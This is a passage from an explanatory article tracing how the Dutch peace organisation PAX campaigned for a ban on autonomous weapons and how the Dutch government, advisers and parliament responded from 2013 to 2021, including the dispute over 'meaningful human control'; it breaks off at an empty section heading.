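# PAX and Dutch policy on autonomous weapons

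## What is PAX, and what did it first ask of the Dutch government?

PAX is a Dutch peace organisation, based in Utrecht, that campaigns for international rules on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. It grew out of two Christian peace groups, the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV) and the Dutch branch of Pax Christi, and was still called IKV Pax Christi in 2013. Its staff attend the United Nations talks on these weapons in Geneva and lobby ministers and members of parliament in The Hague.

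PAX first wrote about the subject in 2011, in a paper on unmanned weapons called *Onbemand maakt onbemind* ("unmanned makes unloved", a pun on the Dutch proverb "unknown makes unloved"). In April 2013 it founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with several other non-governmental organisations. *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is*, a PAX briefing from about 2021, reports that the coalition had grown to more than 170 organisations in 66 countries. Miriam Struyk, who sat on the campaign's board, led the early Dutch work and by 2015 was PAX's programme director for security and disarmament. Daan Kayser later ran its project on autonomous weapons.

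### In, on and out of the loop

Most debates about these weapons start from the "loop", the process of deciding which target to select and attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the government advisory bodies AIV and CAVV, gives the fullest Dutch account of the terms. With a human in the loop, a person selects the target or the specific type of target and the weapon carries out the attack, as many guided missiles do. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects individual targets itself while a person watches and can step in. The Goalkeeper gun on frigates and the Patriot air-defence missile work this way, though an engagement may be over before the operator can prevent a mistake. With a human out of the loop, nobody can stop the attack after activation. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a set area and attacks radar installations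 that match its programmed criteria.

PAX used the same three labels but defined the last one differently. For PAX, "out of the loop" meant that no adequate human control remained at all, and in 2015 it knew of no such weapon in service. Under their own definition, the advisers could name several, including the Harpy. They also counted the human choices made before a launch as part of a "wider loop", and PAX's later dispute with the government centred on this idea.

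### The first attempt in parliament

PAX approached the government before parliament took up the matter. In 2013 it wrote to the Foreign Ministry about a report by Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Heyns wanted states to halt the testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed an international framework. The reply to PAX's director, Jan Gruiters, in the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Dodelijke autonome robotwapens* (2013), dates from August and opens with a polite acknowledgement of the organisation's concerns. That November Struyk and Ekelhof (2013), in *Robotisering van het leger een reëel gevaar*, warned readers of a Dutch foreign-policy journal that several countries were experimenting with fully autonomous weapon systems. (PAX used "fully autonomous" broadly, for weapons that select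 and attack targets without meaningful human control.)

The same month, Bram van Ojik of the green-left party GroenLinks raised "killer robots" in the defence budget debate in the directly elected House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer). The chair announced the item as Van Ojik's "terminators".

Defence Minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert said the ministry was not working on fully automated weapons and had no plans to, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Begroting Defensie* (2013). She said strict procedures governed every use of a weapon system and guaranteed a "man in the loop". She agreed that fully automated weapons raised serious ethical questions and doubted whether anyone could ever use them lawfully. But she thought it was too early to take a position on a ban or a moratorium, partly because there were no clear definitions and no overview of what was in development.

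Van Ojik replied that Heyns had proposed a moratorium precisely because the technology was in its infancy, whereas politicians had started discussing drones only when they were already flying. He asked whether the Netherlands would at least support a moratorium if one came up in international talks. Hennis-Plasschaert would not commit, but promised to consult the foreign minister, Frans Timmermans.

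Van Ojik then tabled a motion, a short statement that members put to a vote, usually to ask the government to do something. Before the vote, the minister can welcome the motion, leave it to the House's judgement or advise against it. A motion that passes carries political weight but does not legally bind the government. Van Ojik (2013), in *Motie van het lid Van Ojik*, asked the government to follow Heyns's call and impose a moratorium on the development, transfer, commissioning and deployment of "fully autonomous robot weapons", described as weapons able to select and attack human targets without human intervention. The motion cited Heyns and did not mention PAX.

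Hennis-Plasschaert asked for time. In the second round of the debate, which the Tweede Kamer's *Begroting Defensie* (2013) also covers, Van Ojik agreed to hold the motion if the government would say, before the foreign affairs budget debate two weeks later, whether it supported Heyns's moratorium.

The cabinet replied on 26 November, in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2013), but neither accepted nor rejected the moratorium. It said it understood the concern. It endorsed Heyns's recommendation that states test new weapons rigorously against international law, and offered to share the experience of a Dutch review committee dating from 1978. It noted that Heyns had not ruled out lawful use of some autonomous systems, mainly defensive ones. It also agreed with him that robot weapons are hard to regulate because military and civilian technology overlap.

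Van Ojik let the motion go to a vote, and on 3 December the House rejected it. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming aangehouden motie begroting Defensie* (2013) lists GroenLinks, D66, the SP, the ChristenUnie, the Party for the Animals and 50PLUS in favour, and every other group, including both governing parties, against. The six parties in favour held about 40 of the 150 seats. Two years later, Grashoff (2015), also of GroenLinks, repeated the request in *Motie van het lid Grashoff*.

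The government and the petitioners were closer on principle than the vote suggests. Hennis-Plasschaert's predecessor, Hans Hillen, had told the House in 2012 that humans are responsible for decisions and that a robot may never have that responsibility. The two sides disagreed about whether to turn that principle into a prohibition before anyone could say exactly what it would cover.

### Geneva

The cabinet preferred to work on definitions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons which cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The specific bans are in protocols to the treaty, one of which outlawed blinding laser weapons before any army had deployed them. That made the CCW an obvious place to attempt another ban in advance. But its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text that all the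 others want. In its later briefing, PAX blamed this rule, and Russia and the United States in particular, for years of delay.

The first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons took place in May 2014, with 87 countries present. The British disarmament group Article 36 urged delegates to discuss "meaningful human control over individual attacks" instead of speculating about future machines, according to its paper *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2015). The term "meaningful human control" caught on. It means that humans must keep enough control over the use of force for it to be lawful and morally acceptable, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. The Dutch ambassador used the term at the same meeting and expressed concern about weapons that might one day operate outside such control. At the second meeting, in April 2015, the Dutch delegation still found it "somewhat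 early for regulation", but was willing to look into whether regulation was needed.

### The June 2015 paper

Two months later, PAX set out its full case in *Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a thirteen-page policy paper with a Dutch subtitle that translates as "why a ban is necessary and what the Netherlands can do". The paper argues for banning weapons that can perform the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets without meaningful human control. PAX did not object to machines that refuel, take off or land by themselves.

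PAX put its ethical objection first and gave it more weight than it would for other weapons. It argued that handing over the decision to kill means handing over morality, which injures the dignity of the people under attack, the soldiers, and the citizens in whose name they fight. Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes reply that a robot feels no hatred and takes no revenge. PAX answered that a robot feels no compassion either, and that a professional soldier has to weigh both kinds of emotion. PAX would object even to a weapon that could obey the laws of war perfectly, so better technology could not meet this objection.

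Most of the legal objections, by contrast, are predictions about what machines will be able to do. PAX thought it very unlikely that a machine could tell soldiers from civilians in a confused setting. Judging proportionality, which means weighing expected military advantage against expected harm to civilians, seemed harder still for a machine. Commanders have to repeat that judgement as an operation unfolds, and nobody can program in advance for circumstances they cannot foresee. PAX also invoked the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people under "the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Finally, it asked whether the manufacturer, the programmer, the commander or the robot would be held responsible for an unlawful killing.

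Its security argument was aimed at readers who might not be persuaded by the ethical one. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers will go to war more readily, and it will face less public pressure to stop because fewer of them die. Secret operations outside recognised battlefields become easier. Rival states will race to build the weapons, armed groups will eventually get them, and opponents may hack or jam them. On this view, any military advantage is temporary and may become a threat to the country that first had it.

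The Dutch government held that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. PAX disagreed. It wrote that it was only an assumption that the laws of war require meaningful human control, and that a treaty could make the requirement explicit. States had added specific bans before, such as those on cluster munitions and landmines. A preventive ban would also have to cover development and production, which in PAX's view required new law in any case.

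PAX was less convincing on weapons reviews. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. PAX praised the Netherlands for doing this thoroughly, and reasonably complained that many states do not and that the results stay secret. But it also wrote that such reviews always come after the fact because they concern existing weapons. Article 36, which PAX reproduced in a footnote, applies to studying and developing a new weapon as well as buying it.

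PAX also held that limits on where and for how long a weapon operates cannot make it lawful on their own, since refugees can move into an area that was empty an hour before. It rejected judging the weapons case by case, arguing that the favourable cases were mostly hypothetical. It said a very small chance of lawful use should not block a treaty unless someone could plausibly show considerable benefits for the protection of civilians. This exception is hard to reconcile with PAX's ethical objection, which is supposed to hold whatever the benefits.

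PAX wanted the Netherlands to take a leading international role and work for an instrument banning the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. At the CCW meeting of November 2015, the Netherlands should press for a formal Group of Governmental Experts, and bring that group concrete proposals on meaningful human control. At the Review Conference in late 2016, it should argue for opening negotiations on a new protocol containing the ban. At home, PAX wanted the government to impose a national moratorium on development, production and use without waiting for other states. The government should also adopt a policy that meaningful human control is essential, with criteria for judging it.

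PAX did not ask for a ban on armed drones, because a remote operator still chooses the target and decides whether to strike. It also did not ask for limits on unarmed military robots or for the scrapping of defensive systems such as the American Phalanx gun, which it regarded as forerunners of autonomous weapons that operate in a fairly closed and controllable setting. It wanted the government to study what human control these defensive systems involve and why the Netherlands considers it sufficient. PAX did not propose its own standard for human control, and listed as an open question whether control should apply to each individual attack, to the weapon system or to its critical functions.

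### The request to the advisers

In April 2015, before the paper appeared, the ministers of foreign affairs and defence put much the same questions to two permanent bodies and asked for a joint report. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) advises government and parliament on foreign policy, defence and development. The Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) consists of international lawyers.

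The ministers asked five questions, which AIV/CAVV reproduced in the foreword to the report. What role could autonomous weapons play in military action, now and later? How might accountability change, and could meaningful human control help? Did autonomous weapons give the CAVV reason to revise its earlier view that existing law was adequate for armed drones? What did the advisers think of Heyns's proposed moratorium, which the cabinet had left unanswered in 2013? How could the Netherlands best contribute to the international debate? The ministers did not mention a permanent ban in any of the questions.

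A joint committee of eight, led by the retired lieutenant-general Marcel Urlings, prepared the report. It consulted four outside experts, Miriam Struyk of PAX and three researchers in ethics or technology. Merel Ekelhof had written the 2013 article with Struyk while interning at PAX. Now a doctoral student, she attended the committee's meetings as an observer. The two bodies adopted the report in October 2015.

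## Why did PAX reject the Dutch definition of meaningful human control?

The advisers agreed with PAX that humans must keep meaningful control over weapons. But they thought people could have that control even over a weapon they can no longer stop, provided they chose carefully beforehand what it would attack, where and for how long. PAX wanted humans to have control at the moment when the weapon selects a target and attacks it.

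### What the advisers argued

AIV/CAVV reserved the term "autonomous weapon" for systems with a human out of the loop, such as the Harpy. The people who launch these weapons set the target criteria and know they cannot stop the attack afterwards. The advisers expected the Dutch armed forces to have a use for such weapons.

In the advisers' view, the weapon makes no decisions, since it follows rules that humans wrote and reacts to what its sensors pick up. A human still decides to use force, but does so earlier, when deploying and activating the weapon. Looking only at selection and attack, which the advisers called the narrow loop, therefore misses most of the human role.

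The Dutch definition covers human control over the "wider loop", meaning the whole targeting process, and is modelled on NATO's targeting procedure. Commanders set objectives, and their staff then identify and rank targets and compare the available weapons. The commander decides and assigns forces. Those forces plan and carry out the mission in the fifth step, and people assess the results in the sixth. An autonomous weapon begins operating only at the end of the fifth step.

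The advisers set three conditions for meaningful human control, which they took from the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. First, people must make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, so an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, knowing nothing else, does not have meaningful control. Second, people must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to keep the attack lawful. Third, the weapon must be designed and tested, and people trained, well enough for them to use it judiciously.

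The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, had asked for a stricter standard, under which commanders would have a full picture of the target area and a quick way to call off the attack. The advisers replied that soldiers have fought without perfect knowledge since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons allow anyone to abort an attack in flight. This is a good argument, because a rule that required every attack to be stoppable would prohibit ordinary artillery shells.

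The advisers wrote that for at least the next ten years, no autonomous weapon would be able to apply the laws of war by itself. Humans would have to do that before launch, and could launch only when they were almost certain that the attack would stay lawful. Such certainty might be possible at sea, under water, in the air or in thinly populated areas, but much less often in the towns where most modern wars take place. A commander who launched recklessly could face prosecution. The advisers therefore thought responsibility would shift towards the commander, rather than leaving the gap in responsibility that Human Rights Watch and others saw.

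The advisers put "fully autonomous weapons" in a separate category. Such a weapon, as they defined it, would run the whole process, from setting the military objective to choosing the time and place, perhaps by rules it had learned on its own. They thought it unlikely that anyone would build one in the next few decades and could not see why a state would want to. But they admitted that growing complexity might gradually reduce human control without anyone intending it.

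The advisers therefore concluded that meaningful human control already followed from existing law and military practice, so no new law was necessary, though a guide to interpreting existing law would help. They considered a moratorium undesirable because the weapons of the next ten years would remain under human control and so would not be unlawful or unethical in themselves. They also considered it unfeasible because much of the technology was civilian, inspectors would struggle to tell a weapon from ordinary software, and states had not agreed on definitions. They recommended that the government review the advice in five years.

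The effect of a moratorium depends almost entirely on how meaningful human control is defined. If choices made before launch count as control, existing weapons meet the definition and a moratorium would stop almost nothing.

### PAX's first reply

PAX (2015) responded in November. It was glad that the ministers had asked for advice, welcomed the report as a way to structure a debate the country badly needed, and saw value in the recommendations on meaningful human control, but it was very critical of the rest. PAX wrote that the report read as if the advisers had been working towards a position they already held.

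PAX headed its first criticism "the loop as loophole". It argued that the wider loop put human control so early in the process that no meaningful control remained over the selection and attack of targets. The advisers had found that machines could not judge for themselves whether an attack was lawful, so humans had to. PAX concluded from this that humans must control the critical functions, whereas the advisers concluded that humans must judge before launch. The underlying disagreement was whether a judgement made before launch still holds when the weapon strikes.

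PAX added that the category of fully autonomous weapons left the reader feeling that the problem had been defined away. That criticism seems fair, because the only weapons the advisers ruled out as a class were ones they expected no state to want.

PAX's second criticism was that the report focused on how much autonomy the Netherlands wanted in its own weapons, and hardly dealt with what would happen if many countries had them or if the Netherlands were the target. PAX found little or nothing on proliferation, an arms race or armed groups, though it acknowledged that the ministers' questions might have led the advisers to this focus. The report does briefly cover some of these dangers. It describes "flash wars", in which the algorithms of opposing weapons trigger each other faster than leaders can follow. It also discusses the spread of the technology, mostly as a reason why controls would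 fail, whereas PAX saw it as a reason to agree on rules early.

PAX's third complaint was a lack of urgency. That summer some 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had called for a ban in an open letter, predicting that such weapons would be feasible within years, not decades. PAX found it strange that the advisers had dismissed this estimate. The disagreement about timing was partly about the definition, because the two forecasts covered different weapons. The advisers' "few decades" referred to weapons that would run the whole targeting process without people, and they agreed that weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves were already in service.

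PAX had a better case against the five-year wait. It wrote that when in doubt you brake, and that there was now a chance to set limits in advance. It quoted Frans Timmermans, who said as foreign minister in 2012 that the rules always lag behind the weapons.

### The government accepts the advice

On 19 November 2015, before the government had responded, Grashoff of GroenLinks tabled a motion during the foreign affairs budget debate. It repeated Van Ojik's request for a moratorium and called the development of "fully autonomous robot weapons" a threat to the right to life. Like Van Ojik's, the motion described these weapons in terms that also fit weapons the advisers called autonomous rather than fully autonomous. The government replied that it understood the public's great concern, but it did not impose a moratorium.

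Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) gave the full response on 4 March 2016 in *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, treating the advice as support for existing policy. Bert Koenders had succeeded Timmermans as foreign minister. The ministers adopted its definition, the wider loop and its conclusion that no new rules were needed. They also agreed that autonomous weapons could have a place in the Dutch armed forces, which in any case had to be ready for opponents who used them.

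The ministers took a firmer position on fully autonomous weapons than the cabinet had in 2013. They rejected both development and use in advance, arguing that such weapons could not comply with international law. But they were using the advisers' category of fully autonomous weapons, which was a remote prospect, so the rejection did not cover a weapon like the Harpy.

It also did not lead them to support a moratorium, even on the weapons they rejected. They repeated the advisers' practical objections and noted that only five of the CCW's 121 members had been in favour at the latest meeting. AIV/CAVV had listed the five, "as far as is known", as Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Few members openly supported a moratorium, but the other 116 had not necessarily considered and rejected one.

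The government had already done one thing PAX wanted. At the CCW meeting of November 2015, the Dutch delegation argued for a formal Group of Governmental Experts that would study meaningful human control, among other topics, but too few states agreed.

### A tank among civilians

PAX responded in April 2016 with a policy brief, *Killer robots*, whose subtitle translates as "the cabinet does not see the problem". PAX again gave some credit, saying that few countries had produced so extensive a study and applauding the support for a group of experts. Ministers seemed to think it was enough for people to program the area, the time and the type of target properly. The brief's main addition was to question who would decide how wide those limits could be. PAX asked whether a weapon could hunt for targets in one street, a city or a whole country, and whether it could do so for an hour or a month.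 It also asked whether the target could be everyone in uniform, or all men over sixteen.

The brief also gave an example in which someone launches an autonomous weapon at an enemy tank, a lawful target, and the tank then drives into a populated area.

Suppose the commander checked that the tanks were crossing open country with no civilians nearby, then launched a weapon that will search the area for some hours and attack any tank it finds. If it finds a tank with civilians around it, the tank is still a lawful target, but the attack may now be disproportionate. AIV/CAVV themselves explained that an attacker must suspend or cancel an attack once excessive harm to civilians becomes likely, but nobody can suspend or cancel this one.

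Under the Dutch definition, the commander had meaningful human control, having chosen the type of target, the area and the period on good information. If villagers die, the question is whether the commander should have launched the weapon. Under PAX's definition, the weapon lacks meaningful human control however careful the commander was, because no human has a say in selecting and attacking individual targets. PAX would therefore ban it, but the government's rejection of fully autonomous weapons wouldn't cover it, because people gave the weapon its task.

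The advisers did not discuss this case, but an answer follows from their reasoning. They wrote that the interval between activation and attack calls for greater restraint, and that a commander cannot escape responsibility by calling the consequences unforeseeable. Every commander knows that tanks move, so the launch is acceptable only if the limits on the weapon allow for that. The search area must end well short of the nearest village, so that the weapon will not follow a tank there, and the weapon must search for minutes instead of hours. If the commander cannot set such limits, the weapon must not be launched.

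This answers the case of the tank that drives away, but it works less well for two other cases in the PAX brief, in which fleeing civilians come towards the target or enemy troops surrender after the launch. Both can happen inside a small area. A shorter search makes them less likely but does not rule them out, and the advisers did not expect any weapon in the foreseeable future to be able to tell a fighter from someone who has surrendered. They could still reply that a shell in flight cannot be recalled either, and that the law accepts this risk. That argument is convincing for a flight of a few minutes, but the longer the weapon searches, the less the commander's judgement at launch applies to the situation when it strikes. The advisers recognised that control weakens with time, area and mobility, but they never said at what point it stops being meaningful.

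PAX's alternative also has problems. A supervisor can abort an attack only with a working connection and enough time, and the advisers counted operating without communications among the military advantages of autonomous weapons. PAX also claimed too much when it wrote that limits set in advance can never be legally, operationally or morally sufficient. They may well be legally sufficient for an attack on a warship on an empty stretch of sea. PAX would still have its ethical objection, which does not depend on whether civilians are harmed.

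### The House asks where the limit lies

The House's foreign affairs committee sent the ministers written questions on 22 April 2016 and received the answers on 30 May. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) records the exchange. GroenLinks, which wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, objected that the government accepted control in the wider loop instead of demanding at least control "on the loop", where a human can still step in.

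The Socialist Party (SP) asked whether control could really end at launch. The ministers answered that in principle it could, and that a weapon could select and attack targets on its own if its use was lawful and humans had enough control before and after the critical phase. They rejected the view that humans must always have control at the moment of selection and attack, because weapons that do both by themselves already existed. That is a poor reason, since the existence of a weapon does not show that people control it well enough. The ministers did say elsewhere that they had deliberately chosen a definition that covers existing weapons, to learn from how humans control them.

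The SP also asked about a case similar to the tank problem, in which a weapon stays in the air so long that circumstances change and someone needs to break off the mission. The ministers replied that a commander who expected such changes would not use the weapon. They said they could not give an exact boundary between meaningful control and its absence, because every situation was different.

D66, a liberal party, put PAX's criticism to the ministers, citing PAX by name. The ministers answered that a commander must consider whether there are enough safeguards to keep the risk to civilians to a minimum, even when conditions change fast. They added that current technology left very few scenarios in which anyone could lawfully use such a weapon. In principle, that brings the government quite close to PAX, at least for Dutch commanders. But the government's position relies on every commander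 in every army showing the same restraint, and PAX had complained all along that the government trusted other states too much.

Both sides cited the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). PAX wrote that the ministers were ignoring its advice to keep control over the critical functions. The ministers quoted an ICRC statement that it was "unclear" whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control during the attack. That statement suggests the ICRC had not yet taken either side. In March the ministers had also overstated their own case by writing that the ICRC shared their view that a moratorium was unfeasible. The Netherlands Red Cross corrected them, and in May they acknowledged that the ICRC had not called for a moratorium but had also said nothing about its feasibility.

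The ministers conceded more on weapons reviews. In November PAX had supported its earlier complaints about Article 36 reviews by pointing out that cluster munitions had passed them. In April it added landmines and objected that reviewers do not consider ethics. The ministers confirmed that types of landmine and cluster munition which treaties now forbid had once passed review, and admitted that they did not have a complete picture of which states conduct reviews. They explained that those weapons had not yet been illegal, and that a review establishes whether armies *can* use a weapon lawfully, not whether they will, which is why the Dutch procedure could attach conditions to an approval. This explanation tends to support PAX, because a weapon that hunts tanks has some lawful uses and so could pass review and still be used over a village.

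The ministers also said that fully autonomous weapons included the "so-called killer robots", and that Dutch diplomacy aimed to prevent anyone from ever developing or using them. PAX used "killer robots" as broadly as "fully autonomous". The government and campaigners could therefore both say they opposed killer robots while disagreeing about weapons already on the market.

They still thought a moratorium undesirable for the next five years, but were now willing to review their position sooner if technology or the international debate gave them reason to. In Geneva, the number of states asking for additional restrictions had grown to twelve by the government's count. The Netherlands sided with the large majority, which wanted a group of experts with a mandate to discuss but not negotiate. That November, shortly before the CCW's Review Conference, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Grashoff* (Grashoff,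 2016) asked the government to press for a negotiating mandate on the production and use of autonomous weapons.

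## Which of PAX's demands did the Dutch parliament take up?

The House of Representatives voted down a moratorium in 2013. In 2019 it passed a motion asking for binding international rules on new weapons, though not for a ban on autonomous ones. The motion was by Sven Koopmans of the VVD, the centre-right party that led the government. PAX's *Breakthrough*, a news item about the vote on 14 May, reports that every party but one supported the motion.

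According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2021), Koopmans wanted the government to join like-minded countries in pushing, in a practical and realistic way, for "a treaty or other binding international regulation" that was as far-reaching and widely supported as possible. The rules would control the production, deployment, spread and use of "new potential weapons of mass destruction", by which he meant weapons that new technology makes cheaper and easier to produce and that could kill on an unprecedented scale.

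PAX presented this as a call for international rules on killer robots. Koopmans did count killer robots among the new weapons, but his request was to control them, not ban them, and it did not mention human control. It also covered only weapons that could cause mass destruction. That might include a swarm of a million drones, but not a single machine that hunts tanks, which PAX wanted to ban. PAX still had reason to be pleased, because the VVD had opposed the moratorium in 2013 and was now proposing binding rules itself. The broad wording probably helped win over nearly the whole House, but it also left the government a lot of freedom.

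### The government's answer to Koopmans

The government used that freedom in a letter of 20 September 2019. According to *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (Belhaj, 2021), the government did not favour a treaty drawn up only with possible future weapons in mind. It argued that existing law already applied to new technology, that extra rules could hold back useful developments, and that the technologies were too varied for one treaty. On autonomous weapons, it still relied largely on the advice of 2015.

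In a committee debate on 3 October, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2019), Bram van Ojik of GroenLinks told Foreign Minister Stef Blok that the government did not seem to be carrying out the motion at all. Blok replied with a list of other work. The Netherlands and five other countries were drafting standards for the trade and use of armed drones. The government planned a conference with makers of commercial drones about misuse by terrorists and others. In Geneva, the Dutch had helped to draw up guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Some of this addressed Koopmans's worries about drones, but it fell far short of leading the effort for a treaty.

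Koopmans also had different worries from PAX. He complained that the debate was too often about what the West may do with fully autonomous weapons, and too little about defence against terrorists, criminals or hostile states that use new weapons of any kind. He suggested that the Netherlands might need an armed drone to shoot down a terrorist's drone. He agreed that someone must always be "in the loop" when force is used. He also urged the government to work with PAX and three research institutes on the conference, so he evidently valued PAX's expertise, even though he had not adopted its call for a ban.

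Salima Belhaj of D66 came much closer to PAX. She defined killer robots as autonomous weapon systems that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and objected to lethal force without direct instruction from a human. PAX had used almost the same two sentences in its news item in May. Belhaj named no source, and she may have got the wording through the wider international campaign, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. She asked for an international ban, and for a national ban until the international one was in place. The national ban resembles the moratorium PAX had demanded in 2015.

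She also repeated PAX's main objection to the wider loop. She said the government cared about human control at the start of an attack but not afterwards, even though the situation on the ground could change. Blok cited the Goalkeeper gun, which a ship's crew can switch off at any moment. Belhaj pointed out that this was a defensive weapon and that she was asking about offensive ones. Blok acknowledged the dilemma and said the question of the on-off switch would need a more detailed answer for such weapons.

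Blok told her that the Netherlands did want a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and that the laws of war already effectively contained one. He described fully autonomous weapons as those in which no human can intervene after activation. Taken literally, that description would make weapons such as the Harpy illegal, although his government's policy allowed them. He also rejected a moratorium because, he said, fully autonomous weapons were already illegal and the Netherlands itself owned semi-autonomous ones.

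Sadet Karabulut of the SP cited PAX by name in this debate, but on armed drones. She said PAX feared that the standards for these drones would become a fig leaf for countries that wanted to use and export them. Blok found that view too gloomy. On killer robots, Karabulut only endorsed what Belhaj had said.

### Belhaj's proposal

In December 2020, more than 170 Dutch scientists in artificial intelligence and robotics wrote an open letter to the government calling for a ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. PAX had the same demand, but the shared wording does not show that it organised the letter or helped write it. Belhaj cited the letter in June 2021 as evidence of support among experts, without connecting it to PAX.

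She did so in an *initiatiefnota*, a paper in which a member of parliament puts policy proposals to the House. Her first and most important proposal was a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and guarantee meaningful human control over the rest. The Netherlands should work for it in the CCW and, if that proved unfeasible within a year, start another process with like-minded countries. She also wanted the government to:

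- press other states to write Article 36 reviews into national law
- list the steps in the targeting process that a human must carry out
- refuse Dutch, EU or NATO money for developing fully autonomous weapons
- fit autonomous weapons with instruments that record data, so that investigators can find out what went wrong
- tell the House about the use of partially autonomous weapons before a military mission.

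Several of these address complaints PAX made in 2015 and 2016 about states that skip weapons reviews and about the lack of criteria for human control. Belhaj also used PAX's comparison with landmines and cluster munitions. In her view, the laws of war already forbade those weapons because they cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, yet armies used them for decades until treaties explicitly banned them.

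She cited two PAX reports and used one of them, a survey of fifty large technology companies, to show how close the danger was. Only seven of the companies had explicitly committed to staying out of the production of fully autonomous weapons. Another 22 had made no such commitment but said they were not actively contributing, and the remaining 21 worked with the military and seemed to have no policy on the matter.

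However, she used the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Much of her legal argument came from the 2015 advice and from articles by Merel Ekelhof, the former PAX intern who had since become a specialist in military targeting. The ICRC had backed new binding rules in May 2021. From then on, members of parliament who wanted a treaty could cite an organisation with more authority than PAX, which makes PAX's own influence harder to trace.

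Belhaj asked for less than PAX on two points. She wrote that a weapon operating by itself for a short time in a small area need not be a problem, because those limits let people control its effects. PAX had argued in 2015 that such limits alone are not enough. She used "fully autonomous" to mean weapons that nobody can limit in this way, or that learn and then act without human approval. Her treaty could therefore have permitted some weapons that PAX wanted to ban.

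On the other point, national action, Belhaj no longer asked for a national ban. She now argued that one-sided rules for Dutch industry would only lead to lost orders and jobs, while companies in neighbouring countries profited.

The House's defence committee sent Belhaj 22 written questions, and the House published her answers on 7 December 2021. The first two questions were about the ICRC's position, and Belhaj said her paper agreed with it in many respects. She did not fully adopt the ICRC's call to ban autonomous weapons that target people, saying this needed more discussion. But she shared PAX's ethical objection, saying it would remain unacceptable to delegate the use of force to a machine, however good the technology became.

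The committee also asked what she meant by a "short period" and a "small area". She replied that this depended on the situation, and that the limits must be tight enough for a person to predict and control the effects of an attack. Like the government in 2016, she gave no specific limits. A treaty based on her definition would have had to set them or leave them to each army.

### The debate of December 2021

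The House debated the paper on 13 December 2021, the day the CCW's Review Conference opened. The government had replied to Belhaj in June. According to Lisa van Ginneken of D66, who spoke in the debate, the government endorsed meaningful human control in that reply but put off most of Belhaj's proposals until it had new advice from AIV and CAVV. That advice came out the week before the debate and recommended an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021) records the debate.

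Defence Minister Henk Kamp praised Belhaj's work but would not support a treaty yet. States had talked for eight years without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is, what meaningful human control means or how existing law applies. The CCW could adopt a treaty only by consensus, so he saw no prospect of one. He thought states should first agree on definitions and then see whether the law had gaps. If it did, the Netherlands would welcome a treaty to fill them.

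Van Ginneken thought states should not wait to settle the definitions before negotiating, since they could work them out during the talks. She was generally right, because negotiators have to define what they are banning. But under a consensus rule, a state that wants no treaty can block the definitions as easily as the treaty. Kamp's argument is therefore a reason not to rely on the CCW, and Belhaj had already proposed a way around the CCW.

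Kamp's account of the definitions was confusing. He said that a Harpy is under meaningful human control if it finds a radar and asks a person for permission to attack, but is a fully autonomous weapon without such control if it decides for itself. This was almost exactly PAX's distinction and differed from the one the ministers had made in 2016, but nobody in the debate pointed this out. Kamp clearly did not intend to change the policy, because he predicted that the government's response to the new advice would only refine its existing position.

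Jeroen van Wijngaarden of the VVD opposed a separate treaty. He said its supporters included Ghana, Pakistan and Zimbabwe, while the Netherlands belonged with its NATO allies. He added that a fully autonomous weapon might be the only defence against missiles flying at nine times the speed of sound. Belhaj replied that Germany, Spain, Belgium and Norway, all NATO members, were among the states that wanted to combine bans with regulation.

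The members then tabled five motions. Van Ginneken submitted three of them with Belhaj, Kati Piri of the Labour Party (PvdA) and Jasper van Dijk of the SP.

| Request to the government | Lead author | Kamp's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Argue at the Review Conference for a protocol or treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, and seek binding rules for partially autonomous ones | Van Ginneken | Against |
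| Call on other states to carry out Article 36 reviews or put them into national law | Van Ginneken | Against |
| Cover partially autonomous weapons when informing the House about a military mission | Van Ginneken | Left to the House |
| Take no new position before the House has debated the government's response to the new advice | Van Wijngaarden | Left to the House |
| Work closely with NATO allies on legal positions and military research | Van Wijngaarden | Left to the House |

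The first motion contained PAX's central demand and, if carried out, would have committed the Netherlands to it that same week. Kamp said the government wanted to study the advice properly first. He called the motion on weapons reviews superfluous because countries had already agreed to conduct them, but this missed the motion's point that many countries were not doing so.

Van Wijngaarden, Boswijk and colleagues (2021) took a different direction in their motion on NATO, *Motie van het lid Van Wijngaarden c.s*. They wrote that Dutch security depended on the allies keeping their technological superiority, and they wanted the Netherlands to work out the meaning of "meaningful human control" with those allies. Kamp thought this sensible but admitted it would be hard, because the United States disagreed with several allies, including the Netherlands. The House adopted the motion. It left the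 government free to support a ban but gave opponents a standard to hold ministers to, which they used the next year.

PAX does not appear in the record of this debate. Kamp mentioned the Red Cross several times and said that the government had helped to fund it and would take its position paper into account.

### PAX in the committee room

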